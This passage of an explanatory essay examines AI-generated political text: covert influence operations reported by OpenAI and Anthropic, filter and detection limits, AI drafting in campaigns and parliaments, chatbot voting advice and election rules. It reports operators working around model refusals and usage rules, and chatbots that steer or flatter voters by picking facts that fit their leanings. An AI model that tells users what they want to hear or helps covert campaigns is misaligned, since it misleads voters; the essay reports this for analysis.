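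Another outlet, Malaysia Pulse, had Claude rewrite real reports from the Malaysian press and from Russian and Chinese state media, including Sputnik and Xinhua, and published the results as independent Malaysian journalism. The deception was mostly in removing the sources, so any impartiality readers perceived came as much from the false label as from the calm prose.

Fake news can also be openly heated. According to Anthropic, one man in Bangladesh used Claude to produce at least 1,500 headlines and 300 invented stories in support of the Awami League, the party that lost power in 2024. He wanted them "hot and aggressive" and simple enough for villagers with limited literacy, and the model's default manner did not stop him from getting that. He then turned them into videos. He evidently did not think his audience needed a neutral register to believe the news.

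None of these company investigations measured whether readers believed the articles. The DC Weekly survey comes closest, but it compared two kinds of partisan articles. Nobody has shown readers neutral and heated versions of the same false story under the same masthead.

### Comments for both sides

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) describes a Chinese operation, "Uncle Spam", that used ChatGPT to argue both for and against American tariffs. The operation's accounts on X and Bluesky posed as Americans, some as veterans critical of the administration, and the operators often generated opposing material in the same session. A second Chinese operation, "Sneer Review", both praised and criticized the closure of the US Agency for International Development.

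An operation that posts 500 comments for tariffs and 500 against them has taken no side. The average stance of its posts would look balanced, although every post was partisan. OpenAI believes the operation Uncle Spam wanted to exploit existing divisions rather than win the argument for either side. That is plausible, but the operators might also have been building a following in both camps for later use, and the posts would look the same in either case.

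The tone of such comments varied a good deal. "High Five", which OpenAI linked to a marketing company in the Philippines, posted large numbers of comments on TikTok and Facebook, each up to ten words long and many with emojis. Most praised President Marcos or criticized his vice president. Storm-2035, an operation probably linked to Iran, posed as Latino residents of the United States and posted lines such as "Diversity enriches our communities", which used what the Institute for Propaganda Analysis called "virtue words". The same tweet combined this appeal to unity with an attack on an opponent, condemning "the politics of exclusion".

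Operators can also make a grievance sound reasonable. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a Chinese campaign on data centers that posted comments about rising electricity costs beside links to genuine news stories. The same group asked ChatGPT to insult Li Ying, a Chinese dissident. The model refused to write inflammatory or personal attacks on him, but it did write the comments about electricity. Limits on hostile language may therefore still allow a covert campaign to produce its more respectable material, which is also harder to spot.

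Daepp and eight coauthors (2025) interviewed fact-checkers, journalists and officials in Taiwan and India, along with influencers and political consultants in India who make AI-generated content. They concluded that deception was neither the main reason for using AI in propaganda nor the main way it had an effect. They sort the uses by whether the AI is obvious or hidden and whether the content promotes or attacks someone. High Five's praise for Marcos was promotional and its use of AI was hidden, so a search for false or abusive posts would miss it.

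### Anger, opponents and reach

The best-known evidence that heated posts spread further than calm ones comes from *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks* (2017), in which William Brady and colleagues analyzed 563,312 tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change. They counted words that express both emotion and moral judgment, as "greedy" does in the angry version of the minimum wage speech. Each additional such word was associated with about 20 percent more retweets.

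For *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* (2021), Steve Rathje and colleagues analyzed 2.7 million Facebook and Twitter posts by American news outlets and members of Congress. Each word that referred to the other political side, such as the name of its party or one of its politicians, raised the odds that people would share a post by 67 percent. This effect was on average 6.7 times as strong as that of moral-emotional language.

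Rathje and colleagues would count the word "Democrats" in "Democrats voted against the bill," even though the sentence mentions the other side without insulting it. Part of what a generated speech of the kind Savoy describes lacks may therefore be mentions of opponents rather than anger. The count can't separate the two, because politicians who mention their opponents are usually attacking them.

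Neither study randomly assigned words to posts, and later work has challenged the first. *Reconsidering evidence of moral contagion in online social networks* (2021), by Jason Burton and colleagues, tested the idea on other collections of tweets. Counting moral-emotional words predicted retweets no better than counting the letters X, Y and Z. Nobody thinks those letters make people share posts, so the result shows how easily a large collection of posts produces a meaningless correlation. Brady and Jay Van Bavel replied with a meta-analysis of 27 studies, which still found an increase, but a smaller one of roughly 13 percent per word.

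Whether a propagandist should prefer a calm or an angry post depends on the size of this effect. Suppose a calm post reaches 1,000 people and convinces 3% of them, an angry version with four moral-emotional words convinces 2% of its readers, and readership grows in proportion to sharing.

| Extra sharing per word | Readers of the angry post | Convinced by the angry post | Convinced by the calm post |
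|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2,074 | 41 | 30 |
| 13% | 1,630 | 33 | 30 |
| None | 1,000 | 20 | 30 |

The two rates of conviction are invented, and no experiment has established that people believe calm posts more. The example shows only that the choice is close enough to depend on a disputed number.

A text's reach can depend far more on who posts it than on how it is written. In an operation that OpenAI calls "Fish Food", a user connected to the pro-Russian Rybar network generated seven tweets in one batch, and six different accounts on X each posted one. The most successful tweet got over 150,000 views from an account with more than 600,000 followers, and the least successful got 57 from an account with 827. The larger account had about 725 times as many followers, and its tweet got about 2,600 times as many views. The remaining factor of between three and four could reflect wording, timing,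 the platform's recommendations and luck, but even if it were all due to wording, the number of followers would matter much more.

Some operators deliberately seek long-term engagement instead of virality. CISO2CISO quotes Anthropic's account of a 2025 operation that took this approach to promote moderate political views. Its accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real ones, though none of its content went viral. It pushed narratives favorable to several countries, including the United Arab Emirates, Iran and Kenya. Of the documented cases, this one comes closest to a covert use of the neutral register, and anyone looking only for viral or extreme posts would have missed it.

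### Why filters for hostile language miss these texts

A toxicity filter evaluates only a post's wording, which may not show that the post is false or who is behind it. The filter therefore treats the same complaint about an electricity bill identically whether a mother in Ohio or an operator in China posted it.

Suppose people write a million comments about tariffs, 5 percent of them hostile, and an influence operation adds 1,000, 2 percent of them hostile. A filter that recognized hostility perfectly would remove 50,000 comments by real people and 20 by the operation, leaving the operation's other 980 up. A filter would do better against posts as hostile as those ChatGPT wrote about the 2024 election in the nine-crisis audit, but an operator who noticed this could ask for politer text.

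People do not reliably catch what filters miss. An experiment with 697 people, described in *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, compared false tweets written by GPT-3 with false tweets written by humans. Participants recognized the human tweets as false slightly more often, with a score of 0.92 compared with 0.89 for GPT-3's. They caught most of both, but they had been told to judge whether each tweet was true, which few people do when reading a feed.

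Operators can also use platforms' abuse rules against their targets. A ChatGPT user connected to Chinese law enforcement described a campaign on X against Hui Bo, another critic of the government. According to the user, the operation provoked Hui with abusive replies and then filed thousands of reports about Hui's responses. OpenAI could not confirm that the reports caused any penalty, but X had restricted Hui's account when investigators checked in November 2025.

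Platforms and AI companies therefore look at what accounts do. The October edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes an approach based on patterns of behavior rather than isolated exchanges with a model. The cases above contain many such patterns. Storm-2035's accounts posted only the operation's comments, and each followed far more people than followed it. Facebook pages presented as newsrooms in Argentina had administrators in Uruguay, Armenia and Pakistan. The 70 fake outlets shared a technical identifier and published within minutes of each other. Goldstein and colleagues point out that this kind of detection works equally well whether a person or a model wrote the text.

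Evidence from behavior is also harder to remove than evidence from style. Several operators removed em dashes, which many readers associate with ChatGPT, and doing so garbled an article on a Ghanaian site. Removing a punctuation mark is easy, but an operator who wants 250 accounts to look unconnected has to give each one a history and a separate routine. Some operators now try to do this. For example, the company behind Malaysia Pulse kept about a thousand fake accounts and made them look ordinary for a while before using them.

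Behavioral detection finds few signals when the account is real. The "Godsin" articles appeared on established news sites, where only editors were in a position to stop them and could have checked whether the author existed. Anthropic also found people using Claude to write for Russian state media, including Sputnik and RT. Those outlets publish under their own names to real audiences, so there may be no fake account involved in publication.

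### What the investigators can see

Companies often rate an operation's impact on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6. Category 1 is activity on one platform that nobody outside the operation picks up. In Category 3, content has reached several communities on several platforms, and in Category 4 it has reached mainstream media.

| Operation | Generated text | What investigators observed | Rating |
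|---|---|---|---|
| Storm-2035 | Tweets posing as local residents | Typically 150–350 views and no likes | 1 |
| Data center campaign | Comments and images about energy costs | Little or no engagement | 1 |
| Uncle Spam | Posts for and against tariffs | Few or no likes on most posts | 2 |
| High Five | Short comments praising Marcos | At most single-digit reactions per comment | 2 |
| Fish Food | Posts in several languages | From 57 to over 150,000 views in one batch | 3 |
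| Bangladeshi fake news | Invented stories for videos | Matching videos on several platforms | 3 |
| No Bell | Commentaries by a fake scholar | Articles on African news sites | 4 |

The news-like commentaries have the highest rating, but the scale measures how far a text spread, not how many people it reached. No Bell got its rating by appearing in newspapers. Its largest Facebook page had about 3,000 followers, while Rybar's main Telegram channel has 1.4 million subscribers. The ratings also depend on who assigns them. Anthropic put the Bangladeshi operation in Category 3 although it found no evidence of an audience beyond the accounts that carried the videos, while OpenAI put High Five, which had a similar lack of pickup, in Category 2.

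Views and likes are poor evidence even of reach. The Malaysian platform could generate artificial views, and one request was for a million on the prime minister's account. Sneer Review's operators generated 220 comments for a TikTok video that showed only 199, so most of its apparent audience was probably the operation itself.

Operators may consider a campaign successful even if no real people read its posts. Many work for a client or a boss who can count posts more easily than changed opinions. Sneer Review's operators used ChatGPT to draft what looked like their own performance review. Instructions in the Argentine case required each fake account to post 20 times a day. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) quotes an investigator saying that generative AI has lowered costs enough for many more firms to offer such services. If these firms are paid by volume, a model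 that can write unlimited comments is useful to them even if nobody reads them.

The published cases are also an incomplete sample, because an AI company has the clearest view of what people do with its own models. When ChatGPT refused to help plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, the user returned two weeks later with a status report suggesting that the campaign had gone ahead with other tools. That user's wider program employed hundreds of people and ran Chinese models on its own computers, where OpenAI could not monitor their use. Google had the reverse problem in May 2026, when it reported that influence operators were using AI to draft and translate articles but that it had not found this material in circulation.

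Companies then choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says the cases it publishes are the most notable and novel ones, not typical misuse. OpenAI has a commercial interest in some of the subjects, most obviously the campaign against data centers, which its business needs. It did acknowledge that the concerns about energy prices were real and that the campaign seemed not to have affected opinion. Independent checks have become harder in the United States. Axios reports that the FBI, the State Department and the cybersecurity agency CISA cut the offices that exchanged information with companies about foreign operations.

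The published record could be biased in either direction. Clumsy operations are easier to catch, so successful ones may be missing. But companies also have reason to publish their most striking cases, so many dull failures may be missing too. The low engagement in most of these reports is good evidence that generating text does not by itself attract an audience. That evidence applies much less to the yacht story, which did attract an audience. Wack and colleagues could measure the persuasive effect of DC Weekly's articles only on people they had paid to read them. Nobody knows how many of the people who shared the story believed it, or how many had a higher opinion of Zelensky before they saw it.

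## Generated text in campaigns and legislatures

Ace Parsi, a Democrat who ran for Congress in West Virginia in 2026, described himself as "personally pretty against AI" and drafted a proposal to block new data centers that local people did not want. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that his campaign still used AI chatbots to text voters. Parsi said this was probably the most complicated decision of his campaign. He chose the chatbots as another way to make people feel "seen and listened to".

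Candidates like Parsi campaign under their own names, so they have less to hide than the operators of fake newspapers, but many still prefer not to mention their use of AI.

### Text messages that answer back

A texting agent is a language model that a campaign has given approved material and instructions for engaging voters. It can hold thousands of conversations a day, record what people care about and, in some campaigns, try to change their minds. The Republican strategist Eric Wilson explained in NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (July 2026) that a human nearly always writes and sends the first text. The AI takes over when somebody replies.

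The company Convos advises campaigns to open with one sentence, an introduction and a question. According to Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent*, the company wants to replace the usual "big block of information followed by a link" with answers to voters' questions. This format leaves little room for the stately style of a generated presidential address. The agent can give specific answers about taxes if the campaign has loaded a detailed plan, but if it has only a slogan, it has to repeat the slogan or make something up.

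Human review happens mostly before the conversation, when staff can approve the source material. They can hardly check every reply when the agent answers within 30 seconds, as Convos promises. Nathan Rifkin, whose company Scale to Win runs texting programs for progressives, told NPR that the risks outweigh the benefits. A chatbot can give false information, and a hostile voter can get it to write something horrific in the candidate's voice.

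The published results measure engagement, not votes. Vector Political, another texting firm, reports that 5 to 10 percent of recipients respond and that 10 to 20 percent of those exchange ten or more texts, so between 0.5 and 2 percent of recipients have a long conversation. The firm also reports 2.5 million texts and 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, which fits those rates if it counts only long conversations.

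Low reply rates limit what even a persuasive agent can achieve. Suppose a campaign texts 100,000 voters and 5,000 to 10,000 reply. If the conversation changed the vote of one replier in 50, a rate made up for this example, the campaign would gain 100 to 200 votes. That could decide a close state legislative race but would rarely matter in a race for Congress. To measure the actual rate, a campaign would have to text a random part of its list and then survey the whole list, including people who never replied. The experiments in which chatbots beat campaign videos can't supply that rate because their participants were paid to take part.

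Takahiro Anno openly tried a similar idea in Japan. A software engineer with no party behind him, he ran for governor of Tokyo in 2024 with an AI avatar on YouTube that answered roughly 8,600 questions about his program in 17 days. He finished fifth of 56 candidates with about 154,000 votes and won a seat in the upper house of Japan's parliament the following year. There is no way to tell how many votes the avatar won him, because its novelty also attracted publicity, but using AI openly did not ruin his political career.

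### Drafts for candidates and their staff

AI drafting is harder to observe than AI texting. A Washington Post analysis of campaign finance records, quoted in Slashdot's *How US Campaigns Are Already Using AI to Try to Sway Voters* (2026), found that 39 congressional candidates had reported paying for an OpenAI subscription. About 30 parties and political action committees had also paid, and the Republican National Committee spent the most, roughly $9,700. These records exclude anyone who used a free account, a personal subscription or a consultant's software. Wilson told the Post that people mostly use AI for emails, ad copy and scripts, but that nobody is going to announce it.

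In a survey by the American Association of Political Consultants, 57 percent of consultants said they used AI at work every day, up from 34 percent a year earlier. They used it mainly for internal tasks. But some campaigns had it write entire websites, mail pieces and speeches, according to Deseret News (2026). Campaigns adopted AI rapidly because they were short of money and eager for shortcuts, according to a New York Times report quoted in Political Wire's *Candidate Websites Are Filled with AI-Written Text* (2026).

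*Shapiro parodies and chatbot phone banks* (Huangpu, 2026) reports that candidates in Pennsylvania also used AI to answer questionnaires. An answer from Ala Stanford, who was seeking the Democratic nomination for a Philadelphia seat in Congress, ended with a leftover line from Anthropic's Claude that began "Want any adjustments?" Human review had failed, since nobody had read the final version carefully. Sean Collins Walsh of The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that her adviser Kellan White admitted the mistake. White said that he had written the answers himself and used Claude only to shorten one. If so, the ideas were his, and the leftover line made Claude's role look larger than it was.

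The best evidence on how common AI drafting is among politicians comes from reporters who ran opinion articles through a detector and then asked the politicians about the results. Route Fifty's *New York politicians are using AI to write their op-eds* (2026) covers articles published in three New York news outlets from May 1. The detector, Pangram, found generated text in 28 articles and classified the other 26 as fully human-written.

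| Response from the politicians whose articles Pangram flagged | Number |
|---|---|
| Acknowledged that they or a co-author had used AI | 9 |
| Could not be sure | 5 |
| Denied using AI | 4 |
| Did not respond | 9 |

The nine who acknowledged using AI included the governor's running mate and the chair of the state senate's technology committee. Their answers are better evidence for the detector's results than any accuracy score from its maker. In the four cases where politicians denied it, the detector may have been wrong, the politician may have lied, or an aide may have used AI without mentioning it. Five were unsure, which shows that politicians do not always know how their own articles were written.

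### "I rise to speak"

British MPs have had a similar argument about speeches. The Independent's *Labour MPs accused of using ChatGPT to write speeches* reports that the Conservative Tom Tugendhat accused Labour members of reading out text from ChatGPT in the House of Commons in 2025. He cited the phrase "I rise to speak", which he called an Americanism. According to DESIblitz, he urged members to keep using the phrase because it made clear that "this place has become absurd".

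Tugendhat was drawing on an analysis by the Pimlico Journal, which TechRound describes as a count of words and phrases in Commons speeches from 2007 to 2025. Words such as "underscores", "streamline" and "navigating" became much more common after ChatGPT launched in 2022. PoliticsHome made its own count of "I rise to speak" in Hansard, the official record of both houses:

| Period | Uses of "I rise to speak" |
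|---|---|
| First eight months of 2023 | 227 |
| First eight months of 2024 | 131 |
| 2025, to about the same point | 601 |

Parliament did not sit for several weeks around the 2024 general election, which lowered that year's count and makes the rise look steeper than it was. The phrase still became 2.6 times as common as in 2023, and ChatGPT is a plausible reason for much of that increase. But the election also brought in more than 300 new members, who may have picked up the phrase from one another. The count also includes members who quote the phrase to mock it, as Tugendhat did three times in a row.

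Even if ChatGPT caused the whole increase, the phrase would prove little about any one speaker. Of the 601 uses in 2025, 374 would be extra, and the other 227, or 38 percent, would have come from people who would have said it anyway. Windows Central's *British politicians are apparently using ChatGPT to write their speeches* reports that members first used the phrase almost 200 years ago. If a member has opened speeches this way since 2010, the phrase is no evidence that ChatGPT wrote the latest one. Looking for the phrase also misses anyone who deletes the first line of a generated draft.

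The phrase also doesn't show how much of a speech a model wrote. The Labour member Mike Reader, whose team plays "ChatGPT Bingo" with other people's speeches, told PoliticsHome that many members use such tools every day for letters and speeches. He defends the practice because he receives more than 500 emails a week. In another PoliticsHome article, a member who uses AI describes a tool set up with the member's own policies and "red lines", and says a human always edits its drafts to remove "generic waffle". A speech produced this way could contain a stock phrase and still express exactly what the member thinks.

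A stronger case against an individual would need drafts, an admission or leftover text like that in Stanford's questionnaire. In the legislature of New Brunswick, Canada, someone apparently read a chatbot's drafting instructions aloud. The classifier that Suvanto and colleagues trained on British and Swedish texts is harder to fool because it uses thousands of words instead of one phrase, but it still gives only a probability.

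### Speeches in Congress

Detectors are more useful for studying a whole legislature, where individual errors matter less. In *Who Uses AI in Congress?*, Decker ran the Congressional Record and the text of all proposed bills from the two Congresses since the start of 2023 through the detector Pangram. Decker found that AI had become a common tool, but that the members who used it did not propose different bills or become more productive.

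Decker also found that AI use spread substantially through staff moving between offices. If generated text becomes more common in a member's speeches after a particular aide arrives, the aide is more likely to be the cause than the member. This is consistent with the case of the New York politicians who could not be sure how their articles were written.

Decker found that the speeches Pangram attributed to AI were substantially more socially progressive than the others, even after adjusting for each legislator's ideology. This is not what one would expect if AI removed political content from speeches. But the adjustment does not establish what caused the gap. If offices use AI mostly for tributes to community groups and write their budget speeches themselves, the generated speeches will look more progressive even if the model changes nobody's position.

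AI may affect the amount of parliamentary text more than its content. The Spectator's *Parliament’s artificial scrutiny* (2026) reports that written questions to British ministers doubled in 2025 and that Commons clerks blamed AI. Civil servants have to answer each question, however little effort it took to write.

### Whether vagueness costs votes

A candidate who reads out a vague generated speech may lose fewer votes than critics expect. In *The Electoral Implications of Candidate Ambiguity* (2009), the political scientists Michael Tomz and Robert Van Houweling had Americans choose between hypothetical candidates placed on a numbered policy scale. Some candidates had a single position, while others had only a range. Ambiguity did not drive voters away overall, and it sometimes attracted them.

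The result is surprising because the standard theory treats vagueness as a risk. If a voter stands at point v and dislikes a candidate in proportion to the square of the distance between them, the expected dislike of a vague candidate is

(m − v)² + s²

where m is the average of the positions the candidate might hold and s² is their variance. A clear candidate at m has no variance, so the clear candidate always does better.

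That conclusion depends on how voters fill in what the candidate leaves out. Suppose a voter is at 4 on a scale from 1 to 7. One candidate is clearly at 5, and the other could be anywhere from 3 to 7.

| How the voter judges the candidates | Dislike of the vague candidate | Dislike of the clear candidate |
|---|---|---|
| All five positions equally likely, distances squared | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| All five positions equally likely, plain distances | 1.4 | 1.0 |
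| Assumes the vague candidate agrees with the voter | 0.0 | 1.0 |

Under the second rule, a voter at 2 would find the two candidates equally good, because the vague candidate is on average 3 points away, the same distance as the clear one. Only the hopeful voter in the last row prefers the vague candidate.

Tomz and Van Houweling found that when candidates had party labels, many voters assumed that a vague candidate from their own party held views close to theirs. Voters did not assume the worst about a vague candidate from the other party, so a candidate could gain among supporters by being vague without losing much among opponents. Without party labels, vagueness appealed mainly to people who did not mind risk or were unsure of their own views.

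Real elections show a similar pattern. Zeynep Somer-Topcu's *Everything to Everyone* (2015) used survey data from nine Western European democracies to study parties that try to appeal to a wide range of voters. When a party succeeds at this, people disagree about where it stands. Such parties tended to gain votes, apparently because more voters saw them as close to their own views. The study was observational, so part of the gain could have other causes, such as a popular leader who attracts all kinds of voters and is seen differently by each.

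However, vagueness can fail when voters have firm views and dislike uncertainty, as the formula predicts, or when they distrust the speaker. In *Clear as Black and White* (2018), Spencer Piston and colleagues found that ambiguous statements helped white male candidates, but racially prejudiced white voters punished black male candidates for making them. An opponent with enough advertising money can also define a candidate's vague promise, telling voters that "housing for everyone" means a tower block at the end of their street.

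These studies concern vague positions, but generated speeches also lack specific facts. A candidate can name a closed factory and the number of jobs lost without saying what she would do about it. That combination might work well, since checkable facts seem to persuade people and a vague position does not necessarily repel them, but none of the experiments here tested it. A speech with neither facts nor a position may benefit from ambiguity but loses the persuasive value of evidence.

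### Revising a generated paragraph

Suppose the legislator from the minimum wage example is now running for the state senate, and her aide asks a chatbot for a paragraph on housing. With no other information, it might write:

> Every family deserves a safe and affordable place to call home. Together, we can build a housing future that strengthens our communities and leaves no one behind.

Nobody could object to this, and any candidate in the country could use it. The aide starts by adding a place:

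> Families in Millbrook are struggling to find homes they can afford, while the old cannery on Water Street stands empty.

People in Millbrook now have evidence that the candidate knows their town, and they can picture the site. Voters elsewhere in the district may wonder what she would do for them. If the aide only told the chatbot to "make it local", the chatbot may have invented the cannery or not known that a brewery moved in last spring, and people in town would notice either mistake.

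Next comes a figure:

> Rent for a typical two-bedroom apartment in the town has risen from $1,100 to $1,450 in four years.

This gives voters a claim they can check, and checkable claims were associated with greater persuasion in the British chatbot experiments. But a wrong number is harder to spot than an imaginary cannery because it looks the same as a right one. Even a correct number can mislead. Rent rose by 32 percent, but if wages in Millbrook rose by 20 percent over the same period, $220 of the $350 increase only matched wage growth.

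So far the candidate has not taken a position. The aide adds a commitment:

> In my first 100 days, I will introduce a bill to fund 120 apartments on the cannery site, with 30 reserved for households earning under $60,000.

This sentence turns housing from a valence issue into a position issue. It gives voters who want the apartments a reason to turn out for her and those who want a park a reason not to. It is also the most dangerous sentence if the model supplied it, because voters will hold the candidate to a promise even if she never discussed it with anyone, whereas a newspaper can correct a wrong rent. The income limit is especially suspect because it is the kind of plausible detail that a model adds to complete a sentence.

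Finally, the aide lets the opponent in:

> My opponent says this would put more cars on Water Street. He is right, and the town expects about 40 more at the busiest hour. I think 120 homes are worth it.

Answering a known objection can make a candidate look honest and prepare supporters to defend the plan, but it also gives the objection more publicity. The aide has to find out what the opponent actually said, since a chatbot asked for "an opposing view" will usually produce a reasonable one whether or not the opponent has ever expressed it. Attributing to him a view he never expressed would be a false statement about a real person, even if it were politely worded.

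The tone is calm in every version, so readers can't use it to tell which details are real. The bland first version contained nothing false, which may not be true of a detailed draft. A safer method is for the aide to collect the facts first and tell the model to leave a marked blank wherever one is missing.

### Asking a chatbot how to vote

Vague candidates face a newer problem when voters ask a chatbot to compare them. Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia, spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT, according to NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (October 2026). ChatGPT responded that it shouldn't try to manipulate his views or tell him how to vote, but could compare candidates by criteria he chose.

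Johnson described himself as "left" on immigration and asked about the Senate race. ChatGPT listed four measures and policies that the Republican senator, Shelley Moore Capito, had supported. It had found less detailed material from her opponent, Rachel Fetty Anderson, and avoided assigning her "generic Democratic positions without evidence". That was more honest than guessing, but it left Johnson with almost nothing to compare with Capito's record, even though the chatbot treated both candidates politely.

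Candidates can supply the missing information themselves. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* describes a study in which chatbots repeatedly cited the website of Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia because its pages on the issues were "detailed" and "clearly labeled". The political scientist Yamil Velez told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that current tools probably favor candidates who are more vocal. But the benefit of a good website may be modest. In an analysis of 1.57 million citations from AI answers about 63 close races, campaign websites accounted for 4.6 percent and local and regional news for 17 percent.

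That analysis, *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026), also checked the answers for accuracy. In an October sample, 13.9 percent of answers about how to vote contained outdated or wrong information, and 5.9 percent could have led a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. If these more serious errors were independent, a voter who asked five such questions would have about a one in four chance of getting at least one. Error rates depended more on the system than on the question. About a third of Claude's answers about voting were wrong or out of date, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's.

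Claude's result shows that a neutral tone does not guarantee accuracy. Claude models did well in Anthropic's own tests of political even-handedness, but those tests did not cover polling dates. A wrong deadline favors no party and contains no loaded words, so a test for slant would not detect it.

Spanish speakers got a refusal, an error or no answer to 32 percent of their voting questions, compared with 14 percent for the same questions in English. A refusal is impartial, but it doesn't give voters the information they asked for. A separate study by the States United Democracy Center (2026) found that chatbots directed voters to their state's official election website less than half the time.

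Chatbots can also recommend a party outright. *Chatbots show political bias and steer voters toward some parties, analysis finds* reports that ChatGPT, Gemini and others tend to favor certain parties when people ask whom to vote for. Chatbots can also make subtler recommendations based on the user's own hints. Johnson called ChatGPT "a people pleaser", and the researcher Rafael Batista told NPR that a chatbot may select facts that reinforce a voter's existing leaning. The voter would become more confident without necessarily learning more. Researchers Hsu interviewed for *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* said it is still too early to say whether chatbots have a consistent bias, but one of them, Adam Berinsky, warned voters not to treat AI as a neutral source.

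A chatbot with better sources might do more good than harm. Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* describes an experiment with 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas during the 2024 election. Some used an AI guide built on data from Ballotpedia, a nonpartisan encyclopedia of elections, and others used whatever source they preferred. Users of the guide rated it accurate and unbiased, and they chose candidates who better matched their policy preferences. The better match is stronger evidence than the ratings, because people also called slanted writing assistants "balanced".

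The number of voters affected is uncertain. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (caucusai, 2026) reports that 15 percent of 1,892 registered voters surveyed in May 2026 planned to get political information from chatbots. Many more were likely to see AI summaries at the top of search results without asking for them.

### Which rules cover text

Most American election laws on AI target deepfakes, which are images, recordings or videos made to look or sound real. *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* (Dale Leal, 2026) notes that there is no federal rule on AI in politics. At least 29 states prohibit or restrict AI in campaign advertisements, according to FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* (2026). Texas, for example, bans political deepfakes in the 30 days before an election, PolitiFact reports. Such a ban does not cover a generated speech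 or op-ed. New York's definition of deceptive media includes text, but only text that passes for a record of something that never happened.

California and North Dakota come closer to regulating generated text. Campaigns there that text people through a virtual assistant have to disclose it in the first message, NPR reports, and New Jersey was considering a disclosure rule of its own. These rules cover conversations, so a candidate who sends a generated letter does not have to label it.

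The European Union's regulation on political advertising, which has applied in full since October 2025, covers text as well as images and sound. Political advertisements, including printed leaflets, must carry a label and identify who paid for them. Online advertisers who target particular groups must disclose whether AI helped choose the audience, but they need not disclose that AI wrote the text.

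Article 50 of the EU's AI Act partly fills that gap by requiring a label on generated text that informs the public about matters of public interest. But no label is required if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The housing paragraph would need no label once the aide had checked it and the candidate had put her name to it.

| Rule | Does it cover text? |
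|---|---|
| State deepfake laws | Rarely |
| California and North Dakota rules on bots | Yes, in automated conversations |
| EU political advertising regulation | Yes, in advertisements, whoever or whatever wrote them |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Yes, but published text is exempt after human review |
| OpenAI's rules on campaigning | Yes |

The AI companies' own rules are in some ways the strictest. OpenAI prohibits candidates from using its tools to generate advertisements or write emails to voters. In 2025, Anthropic narrowed its general ban on campaign material to a ban on deceptive political content and on targeting voters. Parks (2026) reports in *OpenAI starts election ‘war room’ to monitor products during midterm races* that OpenAI had staff watching for violations before the election.

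OpenAI's enforcement was uneven. In the Washington Post's tests, quoted by Slashdot, ChatGPT wrote fundraising texts aimed at mothers in the summer but refused the same request in September. It also wrote a fundraising email for a candidate, then refused an identical request later that day. Two candidates had reported in official filings that they used their OpenAI subscriptions for advertising.

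Wilson, the Republican strategist, finds the rules arbitrary. A campaign may use ChatGPT to develop its policy on early childhood education but not to write a post promoting that policy. The distinction makes some sense if the aim is to limit mass persuasion, but it does little to stop an aide who leaves the word "campaign" out of the request.

Strict rules may also shift AI-generated advertising to less accountable groups. Consultants told the Post they expected campaigns to leave more of it to super PACs, outside groups that can spend unlimited sums, as they already do with negative advertisements. Candidates have another reason to avoid running AI-generated advertisements themselves, because voters distrust messages they know AI wrote.
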